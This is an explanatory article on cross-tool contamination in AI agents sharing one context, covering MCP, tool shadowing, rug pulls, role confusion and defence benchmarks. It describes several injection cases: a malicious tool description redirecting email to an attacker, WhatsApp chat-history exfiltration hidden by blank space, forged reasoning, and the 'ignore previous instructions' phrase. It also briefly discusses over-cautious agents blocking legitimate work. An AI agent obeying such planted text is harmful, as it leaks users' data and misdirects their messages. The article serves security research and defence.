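# Cross-tool contamination in AI agents that share one context window

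## How an agent puts many sources into one context

An AI agent is a large language model joined to software that carries out the actions the model chooses. The model produces text in response to text, and the software acts through tools, which are programs that do things like fetch a web page, search a database, or send an email. Cross-tool contamination is a fault in which text from one tool changes how the agent uses another tool, although whoever supplied that text had no authority to make the change. The two tools may run on different machines, belong to different companies, and have no connection except the text that the model reads before it chooses its next action.

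That text is the model's context window. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) uses "context window" only for the maximum number of tokens, or word fragments, that a model accepts, and calls the text itself the context. People use the two terms interchangeably in everyday speech, and "context window" below means the text.

### The agent loop

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, wrote out the working of an agent as an algorithm. They took as their model OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, and agents like it. In outline:

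1. The software waits for an event, such as a message from the user or a timer going off.
2. It assembles a system prompt from the agent's standing instructions, any relevant memories, the state of the session and the descriptions of the available tools. The user's request becomes a second text, the user prompt.
3. It puts both texts into a message list and sends the whole list to the model.
4. The model returns an output, which the software appends to the list. If the output is a tool call, meaning the name of a tool plus the arguments to pass to it, the software runs the tool and appends the result to the same list.
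5. The software sends the longer list back to the model. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the model signals that the task is complete or the agent reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

The model only writes requests for the software to run. It keeps no separate record between requests, so the software has to send the system prompt and the accumulated messages again each time. A web page that the agent fetched in its second round is therefore still part of the input in its twentieth, unless the software has shortened the message list. Some material lasts longer than the session. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the context of the current task from a cross-task context, which includes stored preferences, summaries of past interactions and the user's list of installed tools. The software keeps these in files or databases and loads them into later sessions.

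Users see only part of the context. Tool calls, tool results and intermediate reasoning normally sit in the message stream, but how much of it appears on screen depends on the application and its settings, as Pirch and colleagues point out. A user may therefore send an email without having seen the sentence in the context that altered it.

### Hosts and servers

Developers once had to connect each tool to each agent by hand. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the connection. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to systems that use MCP, describes the protocol as the de facto standard and says the AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. *The New MCP Roadmap*, by MCP's lead maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), dates the latest specification release to 28 July 2026.

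The agent application, which the protocol calls the host, connects to one or more servers, which are programs that offer tools. It opens a separate connection to each server and requests a list of its tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, according to the specification's *Tools* section (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server's supplier writes all three. The host then merges the tools from all connected servers into one registry for the model, according to the protocol's overview (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When the model calls a tool, the host passes the call to the right server and adds the result to the conversation.

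The Model Context Protocol isolates servers from one another by limiting what they can read. Its design principles say that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. A tool ordinarily receives only the arguments the model passes to it, which is why Jia and colleagues had to devise a way to get an agent to hand over its context. No matching barrier exists for what servers add to the context, so each server's descriptions and results become part of the text that governs how all the others are used.

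MCP does not require a single shared context. The protocol governs how context is exchanged and leaves its management to the host, so a host could keep material from different servers apart. It could also load tool descriptions only when a task needs them, which the overview recommends for hosts with many servers. In practice, a single context is common, and Pirch and colleagues found one in all four agents they examined.

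### A supplier's page, a database and an email

For example, an office assistant might have a web reader from an outside vendor, plus a customer database and an email tool that belong to the company. An employee asks it to summarise a supplier's web page about new delivery terms and send the notes to a colleague. Once the assistant has sent the email, its context window holds the following parts. Each is listed with a trust level, which is how far the part's author is entitled to direct the agent.

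| | Part of the context | Author | Trust level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System instructions | The company | Highest: governs the whole session |
| 2 | Description of the email tool | The company's developers | May explain how to use the email tool |
| 3 | Description of the customer database | The company's developers | May explain how to use the database |
| 4 | Description of the web reader | The outside vendor | May explain how to use the web reader |
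| 5 | Request for a summary and an email | The employee | May direct the task, within the limits of part 1 |
| 6 | Call to the web reader, with the page's address | The model | No authority of its own: acts for the employee |
| 7 | Text of the page | The supplier, and anyone else who can write on the page | None: material for the summary |
| 8 | Call to the email tool, with the colleague's address and the notes | The model | No authority of its own: acts for the employee |
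| 9 | Confirmation that the message went out | The email tool | May report on that one call |

The task does not involve the customer database, but the database's description is still in the context, and the assistant could query the database in any round.

The last column is a judgement about who ought to decide what, and software rarely records it in that detail. Tool annotations are labels by which a server can declare its tools read-only or destructive. In a post about them, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) advise treating anything a tool treats as external as a possible source of untrusted content, which covers part 7. Part 4 is less well covered because, according to the same post, most applications trust a server if the user installed it and draw no finer distinctions. The vendor of the web reader is therefore trusted in the session for more than web reading, although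 nobody intended this.

### Two routes from one tool to another

Li, Cui and colleagues, in *Les Dissonances*, a study of malicious tools that the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium published in 2026, put the loop into symbols. An agent has a set of tools, and each tool consists of a description, an implementation (its code) and arguments. Write D for the set of all the descriptions and Sᵢ for the agent's context at step i. Each step then has two parts:

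Tᵢ = select(Sᵢ, D)

sᵢ = exec(Tᵢ, Sᵢ)

The model selects one or more tools, Tᵢ, on the basis of the current context and the whole set of descriptions. The software executes them and obtains an output, sᵢ, which it incorporates into the context. Li and colleagues state that last step in words. As a formula it reads:

Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ + call + sᵢ

where the plus sign means "followed by". Selection needs a slightly wider reading than the name suggests. As Jia and colleagues describe it, the model settles in one go whether to use a tool, which one, and what data to pass to it. So everything on which the choice of tool depends can also affect the recipient of an email or the terms of a database query.

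One tool can therefore affect another in two ways. The first is through its description. Every selection includes all of D, so the vendor's description of the web reader is an input to the choice of email recipient, just as the description of the email tool is. This is true from the first step, even if the agent never calls the web reader. The second is through its results. Once the web reader has returned the supplier's page, the page is in S₂ and in every later context, so it is an input to the email call. A tool's results can affect only what the agent does after the call. If the assistant had sent its email before it read the page, the page could not have affected the email, but the description still could have.

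In the formulas, a tool's code appears in exec but not in select. Even badly written code in the web reader can therefore affect the model's use of the email tool only through what it returns. An inspector looking for cross-tool effects has to read the tool descriptions and the returned text as well as the code.

Treating D as fixed is a simplification, because MCP lets a server change its list of tools and notify hosts that have subscribed to such changes, which typically then fetch the new list. The tool descriptions may therefore be different a month after an employee connects a server.

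### What counts as contamination

Agents depend on one tool's output influencing later calls, including calls to other tools, so this influence cannot in itself be the fault. In the tools specification's shopping cart example, one tool creates a basket and returns an identifier, and the model is supposed to pass that identifier to a second tool that adds an item. The specification also recommends passing a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its next attempt.

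Cross-tool contamination occurs when text from one tool changes how an agent calls another, without having the authority to do so. Suppose a line on the supplier's page asks AI assistants to include a list of customers with any notes about the page. If the assistant queries the customer database and attaches the list to its email, the page has changed the use of two tools, although the supplier was entitled only to have its delivery terms summarised. The same change would count as contamination if it came from a sentence in the web reader's description, even if nobody intended harm. For example, a vendor thinking only of page summaries might write "always answer in English" into a description, and the assistant might then write an email in English when the employee wanted it in German.

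To test the causal part of the definition, one can run the task several times with the suspect text in the context and several times without it, then compare the calls to the other tool. Repeated runs are needed because models vary from run to run. The part about authority can't be measured, because it depends on someone's decision about what each source may direct, as in the last column of the table.

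Several related problems fall outside the definition. One is a tool that does harm only when the agent calls it. Shen and colleagues describe a code formatter that, when called, also searches nearby folders for configuration files and extracts database passwords from them. The program itself does the harm, without changing how the agent uses its other tools.

A false value that misleads an agent without instructing it differs from contamination. If the supplier's page gives the wrong delivery date, the notes will repeat it, but the email still goes to the right person with the content that the employee asked for. The supplier was the proper source for the date but got it wrong. Li and colleagues call the deliberate version polluting, and their demonstration shows that it can occur alongside contamination. They built a tool whose description offered to prepare the input for a YouTube search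 tool. When the search concerned a certain presidential candidate, the tool returned search terms about a scandal. Those terms are a false value and contain no instruction. However, the description had already contaminated the agent's use of the YouTube tool by inserting an extra step before it. If the supplier's page listed a wrong email address for the colleague, that would be a borderline case, because the page gives no instruction but the supplier is not a proper source for that address.

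One user's information can contaminate another user's results even when an agent uses only one tool. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that serve several people from one shared memory or conversation. In its example, one user explains that "last year" means the past twelve months, and the agent stores this and later applies it to another user who meant the calendar year. With agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, conventions carried over in this way changed the outcome in 57 to 71 per cent of test runs, depending on the dataset. The researchers chose conventions that would cause errors in related tasks, so the figures show how readily a convention carries over under those conditions, not how often this happens in an ordinary office.

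### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

The line about customers on the supplier's page is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction that somebody plants in content an agent will read while working for someone else. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. The applicant can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

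Injection and contamination overlap, but either can occur without the other. If the CV only changes a verdict, no other tool is involved, so this is injection without contamination. The vendor's stray remark about English is contamination without an attack. Most of the research concerns cases that are both, where a planted instruction changes what the agent does with a different tool.

David C recommends treating the problem as a confused deputy. In computer security, that is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The assistant in the example may read the customer database because the employee may. The supplier may not, but its text can reach the assistant. Programmers can fix a classic confused deputy, for instance by making the program check who is behind each request. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so designers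 should limit the damage instead of waiting for a complete fix. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison, a software developer who writes on AI security, and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. Applied strictly, the rule would take away both the database and the email tool as soon as the supplier's page arrived. This would prevent the theft of the customer list, but it would also prevent the assistant from sending the employee's notes.

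### Names in use

Researchers have not settled on a shared vocabulary. *MCP-38* uses "confused deputy" in a narrower sense, for intermediary servers that mishandle their clients' login permissions. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) uses "context contamination" for an agent whose own failed attempts stay in the context and make the next attempt worse, with no outside source involved. Li and colleagues use "cross-tool harvesting and polluting" for both the theft and the corruption of data by a tool.

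The most common name for the central case is tool shadowing. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) used the term for a malicious tool description that changed how an agent handled a trusted email tool. Within days or weeks, the term was also used for a malicious server that overrides or intercepts an agent's calls to a trusted one, in a definition that Willison reproduced on his blog in April 2025.

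*MCP-38* covers both meanings in a single entry, MCP-14, "cross-server tool shadowing". The full entry describes instructions from a malicious server that persist in the model's context and later influence how the agent uses the tools of trusted servers. These instructions can arrive in a tool's description or in its responses. In one scenario, a weather server's hidden instruction makes the agent add a blind copy to every email, and the logs show only a legitimate message from a legitimate tool. The entry covers cross-tool contamination only when the source is a malicious server and the tools are on different servers. The supplier's page would come under indirect prompt injection instead, because the web reader's server isn't malicious and only relays what a third party wrote.

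The summary table in *MCP-38*, however, describes MCP-14 as a name conflict, in which a malicious server displaces a trusted tool by offering one with the same name. This can happen because MCP expects tool names to be unique only within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool called "search". But a name conflict is a separate mechanism from contamination. It makes the agent call the wrong tool, and the host can prevent it by adding a server identifier to each name, as the specification advises. No naming scheme prevents contamination, because the agent is already calling the right tool, but with the wrong arguments or at the wrong moment.

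## Why models keep sources apart only imperfectly

A person can draw up a table of who may direct the office assistant, and in what, but the model receives a much cruder version. Developers sort the context into a few roles: system text from whoever runs the application, user text from the person making requests, tool text from the tools' results, and assistant text from the model itself. Many recent models have a further role for the reasoning they write before an answer. The software puts special tokens around each message to mark its role, then joins the messages and their markers end to end. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the result as a single continuous stream of tokens.

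### From role markers to attention

The model converts each token, role markers included, into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers. An operation called attention combines them. For the token at position t, one attention unit computes

oₜ = Σᵢ≤ₜ αₜᵢ vᵢ

αₜᵢ = exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ≤ₜ exp(qₜ · kⱼ / √d)

Here the vector vᵢ is the information that token i contributes, and αₜᵢ is its weight. The weight depends on how well the query qₜ, which the layer computes from token t, matches the key kᵢ, which it computes from token i. Both are vectors of length d. An exponential is never zero, so every token up to position t gets some weight, however small.

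The formula excludes only later tokens and has no term for who wrote token i. When the assistant writes the address line of its email, the sum includes tokens from both the employee's request and the supplier's page. Some models limit certain layers to nearby tokens to save computation, but that limit depends on the tokens' distance, not on who wrote them, and other layers carry the information further.

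Role markers can still make a difference, because attention's weighted sum includes them too. Training can adjust how the model computes its queries, keys and values so that text after a tool marker has less influence on the next action. The architecture enforces no boundary between roles, but a trained model may still respect one nearly all the time, so a low failure rate doesn't show that anything is enforcing the boundary.

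A database that checks permissions refuses an unauthorised query however it is worded. With a model, one can only measure how often text from the wrong source controls what the model does, and that rate depends on the attacker. An adaptive attacker, who sees whether an attack worked and rewrites it accordingly, is much harder to resist than a fixed list of known attacks.

### Marking the untrusted text

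The easiest remedy changes only the input and needs no retraining. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a family of such changes. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) lists its three forms as delimiters, datamarking and encoding. Delimiters are strings that mark where the untrusted passage starts and stops. Datamarking spreads a mark through the whole passage, for example by putting an unusual symbol between all the words. Encoding rewrites the passage in another notation, such as Base64, which the model has to decode as it reads. In each case, the instructions explain the marking and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked passage.

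An attacker who knows the delimiter can write a fake closing delimiter and continue as if outside the passage. Datamarking makes this harder because a forged instruction would carry the mark too. Encoding makes it harder still, but works only with models that decode reliably. All three methods depend on the model following an explanation of how the passage is set apart, and that explanation is also just text in the context.

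Gros and Gleave, of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tested the simplest kind of marking, a written warning that a passage is untrusted and may try to manipulate the result. Models graded answers while an automated attacker repeatedly revised a planted text to win a good grade. In one task, the warning cut the attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 43 to 2 per cent. But across all 42 comparisons, it clearly helped in 7, clearly hurt in 3 and made no clear difference in the rest. A developer can't know whether the warning will help without testing it on the specific model and task.

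### Training models to rank sources

Instruction hierarchy training, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the model rather than the input. The developer trains the model on conflicts between roles and rewards it for following the higher-ranking one. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks system text above user text and user text above tool text, and gives tool messages "no authority". Two related methods, StruQ and SecAlign, fine-tune a model to respect a fixed division of the prompt into instructions and data. SecAlign does this by preference training, which pairs a response that carries out the real instruction with one that carries out the planted instruction, and raises the probability of the response to the real one.

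Simple attacks do badly against models trained in this way. Gros and Gleave mention a small experiment from the SecAlign paper, in which researchers put the real instruction in the user's message and the data in the output of a dummy tool. "Ignore previous instructions" attacks then succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 1 per cent of the time. Adaptive attackers did far better. Ye and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, in which human attackers routinely reached 100 per cent success against models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks.

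A model can also score well in training by learning where the real instruction and the data appear, if their positions are the same in every example. According to Ye and colleagues, Wang and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on fixed pairings of role and task produces such shortcuts. Ye and colleagues' own measurements point to a similar problem with system text. The later a passage came in the context, the less strongly the model represented it internally as system text, and adding system markers to it had no effect. This may be why models follow instructions less reliably near the end of a long system prompt.

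### Style as a substitute for markers

A model may resist a planted command for at least two reasons. It may represent the web page as tool output, in which case the wording of the command shouldn't matter. Or it may have seen many requests to send password files to strangers during training, and refuse anything similar. In that case, an unfamiliar attack would get through.

Ye and colleagues built classifiers that read a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token, and estimate which role the model has assigned to that token. They trained the classifiers on ordinary web text, wrapping the same passages in the markers of each of five roles so that the classes differed only in their markers. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's reasoning registered as 85 per cent reasoning with the correct markers, 83 per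 cent with no markers, and 85 per cent when the entire conversation was wrapped in user markers.

For agents, the important case is tool output that reads like a user's request. Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and put the users' words inside tool markers. In four models, that text still registered as 76 to 88 per cent user and at most 20 per cent tool.

They then tested whether this predicts what an agent does. They hid a command to send out a file in web pages the agent had to summarise, and surrounded it with one of 212 framings. Some framings imitated chat formatting, and others merely stated that the next text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2 per cent of the time when it registered least strongly as user text and 70 per cent when it registered most strongly. The link held even among framings that claimed the same role.

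Another attack imitated the model's own reasoning. An ordinary command planted in a page succeeded in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts on every model but one, where the rate was 26 per cent. When the page also contained forged reasoning in favour of obeying, the rates rose to between 56 and 70 per cent. In a parallel test on harmful chat requests, absurd reasons worked about as well as plausible ones. However, rewording the forged reasoning in that test to remove the model's typical style while keeping the argument cut the success rate from 61 to 10 per cent.

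Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal representation, and that models resist attacks because they have memorised attack patterns. Their results show convincingly that style can override role markers. The evidence for memorisation is weaker, because they infer it largely from the failure of role markers and the success of new attacks. The models they probed had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. For the office assistant, a supplier's page written like a message from the employee is more dangerous than one that only contains an instruction.

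### Labels on every token

If style can drown out a marker at the start of a message, a developer can attach the label to every token of the message instead. The usual place to do this is the embedding, the vector that stands for a token when it enters the first layer. In its simplest form the change is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + s(rᵢ)

where xᵢ is the ordinary embedding, rᵢ is the token's role and s(rᵢ) is a vector that the model learns for that role. Other designs rotate the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed angle. The word "send" then enters the network as a different vector depending on whether it came from the employee or from the page.

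The software sets this label, so an attacker can't forge it by writing a false marker or claiming to be the user. It also marks the middle of a long page as strongly as the beginning. But the attention formula stays the same, and its sum still includes the data tokens. The model still has to learn to treat the labelled tokens differently, and it could learn a shortcut here too. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model from a developer can't use it.

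Ye and colleagues list such embeddings among the proposed defences, but they probed four ordinary models. They suggest using their classifiers to check whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or only teaches it to recognise more attack patterns. For embeddings, that would mean checking whether the model still represents user-like text as the user's when it carries a data label. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks would not settle this, because memorising attack patterns could produce the same result.

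### Source and trust in a single role

A developer who can't retrain the model can still use its existing roles. Since tool text ranks lowest, the developer might wrap an untrusted passage in a mock tool call. The software inserts a message in which the model appears to call a tool, then presents the passage as the result. Gros and Gleave expected this to make models more robust, but in their May 2026 test it had no general benefit and in many cases made models less robust.

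The researchers tested wrapping on seven models and three grading tasks: marking school mathematics answers right or wrong, scoring responses from 1 to 10, and choosing the better of two responses. For each combination of model and task, three attacking models searched for a text that would get an undeserved good grade. Each search ran for seven rounds, and the attacking model saw the results of each round before starting the next. The researchers then tried the best text from each search on 60 new items. In 60 comparisons between wrapped and unwrapped versions, attacks succeeded more often with wrapping in 29 and less often in 1, while 30 were inconclusive.

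The mathematics task gave the clearest results. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 43 per cent of the time when everything was in one user message and 91 per cent of the time with the mock tool. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 28 to 60 per cent. The written warning that had worked well on GPT-5.4 failed when the researchers combined it with wrapping, and attacks succeeded 63 per cent of the time. Reasoning before answering helped. When the researchers replayed the attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with a medium amount of reasoning, the success rate against the wrapped version fell to 27 per cent, from 97 per cent in the main test.

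Gros and Gleave suggest that the tool role signals both where a text comes from and how far to trust it. In training, tool results are usually right. A search engine or calculator is often a better authority on facts than the user, even though neither tool may give orders. Many of the successful attacks exploited this by claiming that a system had already verified the answer, which sounds more credible in a tool's output than in a student's answer.

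This explanation is a conjecture, since the researchers did not examine the training data, and grading is a different task from running an agent. But it fits the office assistant, where the supplier's page and the email tool's confirmation both arrive as tool text. The assistant should believe the confirmation and take the delivery terms from the page, but it should not follow instructions in either. A developer cannot simply train the model to ignore every instruction in tool text because, as Gros and Gleave point out, a user may ask a coding agent to complete the to-do items in a file, which makes the instructions in that file the task.

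### Caution and discrimination

A prompt that makes an agent refuse more attacks may only have made it refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, a study from November 2026, separated the two effects with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

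d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into its position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model tells safe from unsafe requests better. A lower c means that it is readier to refuse. For example, a model that refuses 90 per cent of unsafe and 10 per cent of safe requests has a d′ of about 2.6. If a new prompt moves those figures to 96 and 20 per cent, d′ is almost unchanged. The model catches more unsafe requests and turns away twice as many safe ones.

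Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, such as prompts to refuse, to ask for clarification or to distrust quoted text. They wrote each kind at three levels of detail. More detailed prompts lowered c from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, while d′ barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). The kind of prompt had a small and inconsistent effect on d′ and a much larger one on c. d′ varied far more between models than between prompts, which suggests that discrimination comes mainly from how developers build and train a model. The comparison between models is rough, however, because the three most advanced ones saw only 28 to 30 requests each.

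One kind of prompt, which told the model to treat text from tools, documents and quotations as untrusted, raised the share of responses that visibly did so from 0.23 to 0.96 per cent. This small rise probably understates the effect, because the classifying model saw only the responses, and an answer that ignored a planted instruction without saying so could look like ordinary compliance. Gupta and Tanwisuth did not test agents either.

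An over-cautious agent would block legitimate work. If the assistant refused to attach any customer list to any email, it would stop the supplier's trick but also reject an employee's legitimate request. Ye and colleagues make the same point about memorised defences, arguing that a model that has learned to distrust uploads must also distrust the user's own uploads unless it can tell who asked for them.

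### Attack rates in current models

Developers now publish injection rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adversarial training with GPT-Red, an automated system that generates injections. In OpenAI's internal tests, resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, while resistance to users' attempts to override system or developer instructions was 99.99 per cent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) noted that attacks through tools and outside content also succeeded more often than direct ones in the previous generation.

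The security firm Gray Swan runs outside tests for several developers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's July 2026 figures for Claude Opus 5, including no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Figures for older models come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from the news site VentureBeat, which reported on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

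| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 100 | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
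| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |

These figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's 0.21 per cent is an average over single queries, while its 8.5 per cent is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, on attacks that Gray Swan had selected. Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because the attacks and the safeguards in force may have differed. Newer models also exist, including one that Anthropic released in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

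### How much a low rate is worth

Training has made successful attacks much rarer. The Gray Swan rate fell by about two thirds within one generation for both companies. OpenAI also tested its models with a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52 per cent of samples and GPT-6 Astra in none. A model that does its ordinary work and still ignores nearly all planted instructions has learned something about sources, even if nobody can say exactly what. For someone whose assistant reads a few supplier pages a week, the drop in successful attacks may remove most of the practical risk.

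The test results are open to doubt because of how the attacks were chosen. OpenAI used GPT-Red for both training and the internal evaluation, so the 99.79 per cent measures resistance to a kind of attacker the model had been trained against. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks date from April 2026 or earlier, months before GPT-6 Astra was released, so presumably nobody had adapted them to that model. A real attacker can adapt attacks to the model and choose the setting where it is weakest. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in a coding environment, but when it controlled a screen, attackers got through 57.1 per cent of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. Even if each attack is unlikely to succeed, the chance that one will grows as an agent reads more pages. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

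The two cases are compatible, because a measured rate holds only for the attacks, settings and number of attempts in the test. A company can use it to estimate how often similar attacks will cause trouble, but it puts no upper limit on what a new attack could do. Whether the rate is low enough depends on what the agent can reach. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that defences within a single component can't deal with the risks of connecting models to other software. This explains the interest in limits outside the model, such as giving untrusted pages to a separate model without access to consequential tools.

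The published rates also leave out accidental contamination. They count how often attackers achieve their goals, so a vendor's stray instruction to "always answer in English" would not show up, even if it changed every email the assistant sent.

Ranking sources by role works only if each text is labeled with the right role. In the agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, tool descriptions are part of the system prompt, so the outside vendor's description of the web reader has the same role marker as the company's instructions. Even a model that had learned the hierarchy perfectly would have reason to rank the vendor's sentence above the employee's request.

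## How a tool's description changes the use of other tools

The vendor's description of the web reader enters the office assistant's context as soon as the assistant connects to the server, before the employee has made any request. The title of *Jumping the line* (2025), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, refers to the server's text reaching the model before the user has had any tool call to approve or refuse.

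The model treats tool descriptions as guidance, as intended, and they may legitimately mention other tools. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, examined 125 harmless descriptions from ten MCP servers, and at least six of the descriptions named a sibling tool, for example to recommend it instead. MCP doesn't restrict a description to its own tool or limit its length, so the web reader's vendor can write about the email tool as freely as the company's own developers can.

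Agent software generally adds no check of its own. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of eleven agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, and found that all eleven pass tool descriptions to the model unchanged, without checking for embedded instructions. The descriptions of individual arguments in a tool's input schema are passed on in the same way, so a supplier can insert text in more than one place.

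### The addition tool and the misdirected email

Invariant Labs demonstrated the effect on 1 April 2025 by connecting Cursor, a coding agent, to two servers. A trusted server offered a tool for sending email, and a malicious server offered a tool for adding two numbers. The description of the adding tool contained a false claim that, for technical reasons, the email tool had to send all email to one address, which belonged to the attacker. It also contained an instruction to hide this from the user.

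Cursor sent the user's email to the attacker, even though the user had named another recipient. The request involved no arithmetic, so the agent had no need to call the addition tool. The email server carried out the call it received. In the session log, the changed recipient appeared only in the arguments of that call.

Invariant Labs reported no success rate, and a test of one agent from early 2025 is weak evidence of how often others would make the same mistake. The email experiment does show that a malicious tool can do harm without being called. The agent called only the trusted tool, so blocking every call to the malicious server would not have stopped the attack. In a companion experiment, the addition tool collected private files through an extra argument, which could work only if the agent called that tool.

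*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a formal model of agents. Cutting off only the server that supplied the description does not stop shadowing, because the harmful call goes to a different server. A stricter rule withdraws every tool but one as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. But the agent reads the tool descriptions first, so this rule would take effect at the start of the session.

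### What the user approves

Users can typically object when they connect a server and again when the agent is about to call a tool, but neither chance helped much here. On connection, many applications showed only a tool's name or a simplified summary, while the model received the full description. Before the call, the user, who had just asked for an email, saw a request to send one through a trusted tool. Such a confirmation lets the user approve the action but doesn't show whose text influenced it.

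A careful user could still have noticed the wrong address, but Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published six days later, showed how easily a user could miss it. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for the messaging service WhatsApp and to a malicious server whose only visible tool returned a fact of the day. The malicious tool's description made the agent send outgoing messages to the attacker's number. It also made the agent attach the user's chat history if an earlier call had already loaded it into the context.

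Cursor asked for confirmation before sending, but the dialog showed the recipient only as a phone number, which few people would recognise as wrong. Blank space pushed the stolen text out of view, so the visible part of the message looked like a short greeting. The agent never called the fact tool, and the data left through WhatsApp itself. Running the malicious server in a sandbox, which restricts what its code can reach, would therefore have made no difference.

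### Descriptions that change after approval

The WhatsApp demonstration was also designed to get past users who read descriptions before approving them. The malicious server supplied a harmless description when the user first connected it and the altered one only on its second launch. The applications that displayed descriptions at installation did not notify users of later changes, so the old approval covered the new text. Security researchers call this switch after approval a rug pull. An attacker can limit it to a particular group of users or a short period, which makes the attack hard to trace.

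Microsoft (2026) describes how this could happen in a company. A finance team builds an agent that can query a vendor database, read correspondence and call an outside service that checks invoices. The service's owner within the team approves it without a separate security review. Weeks or months later, an update changes the service's description but not its name or visible summary. An analyst then asks the agent a routine question about one supplier. The agent collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and includes a summary of them in its call to the service, because the new description presents this as a requirement for detecting fraud.

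In this scenario the agent does call the outside tool, but the tool's description also changes how the agent uses the company's own data. Every step stays within the permissions the team granted. Microsoft presents the case as an attack pattern and names no victim, though it says such techniques were used against a growing range of business agents in 2026. It recommends reviewing changes to a tool's description as strictly as changes to a system prompt.

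The developers of agent software disagree about whose job that is. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about related weaknesses to four organisations, and all five were rejected. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that the host protects against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls, but the WhatsApp demonstration got past that safeguard. LangChain, the most widely downloaded of the frameworks, replied that its library should pass on information exactly as the server supplies it. Microsoft's security response team said that the documentation of its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted, which is hard to reconcile with the advice in Microsoft's own post. Instead of relying on call review, a host can compare each description with the version the user approved, which is known as pinning, but none of the frameworks in the study did so.

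Changes to tools may become harder to follow when web pages offer tools to agents. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who controls a third-party script on a page, such as advertising code. The script can alter the list of tools while the agent is using the page, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to install a server.

### How often explicit instructions succeed

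Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured these attacks in *MCPTox* by adding a poisoned tool to the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers and giving ordinary requests to 20 model configurations. An attack counted as successful only if the model chose a legitimate tool to do the harm. The average success rate was 36.5 per cent, and the highest was 72.8 per cent, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model openly refused in fewer than 3 per cent of cases.

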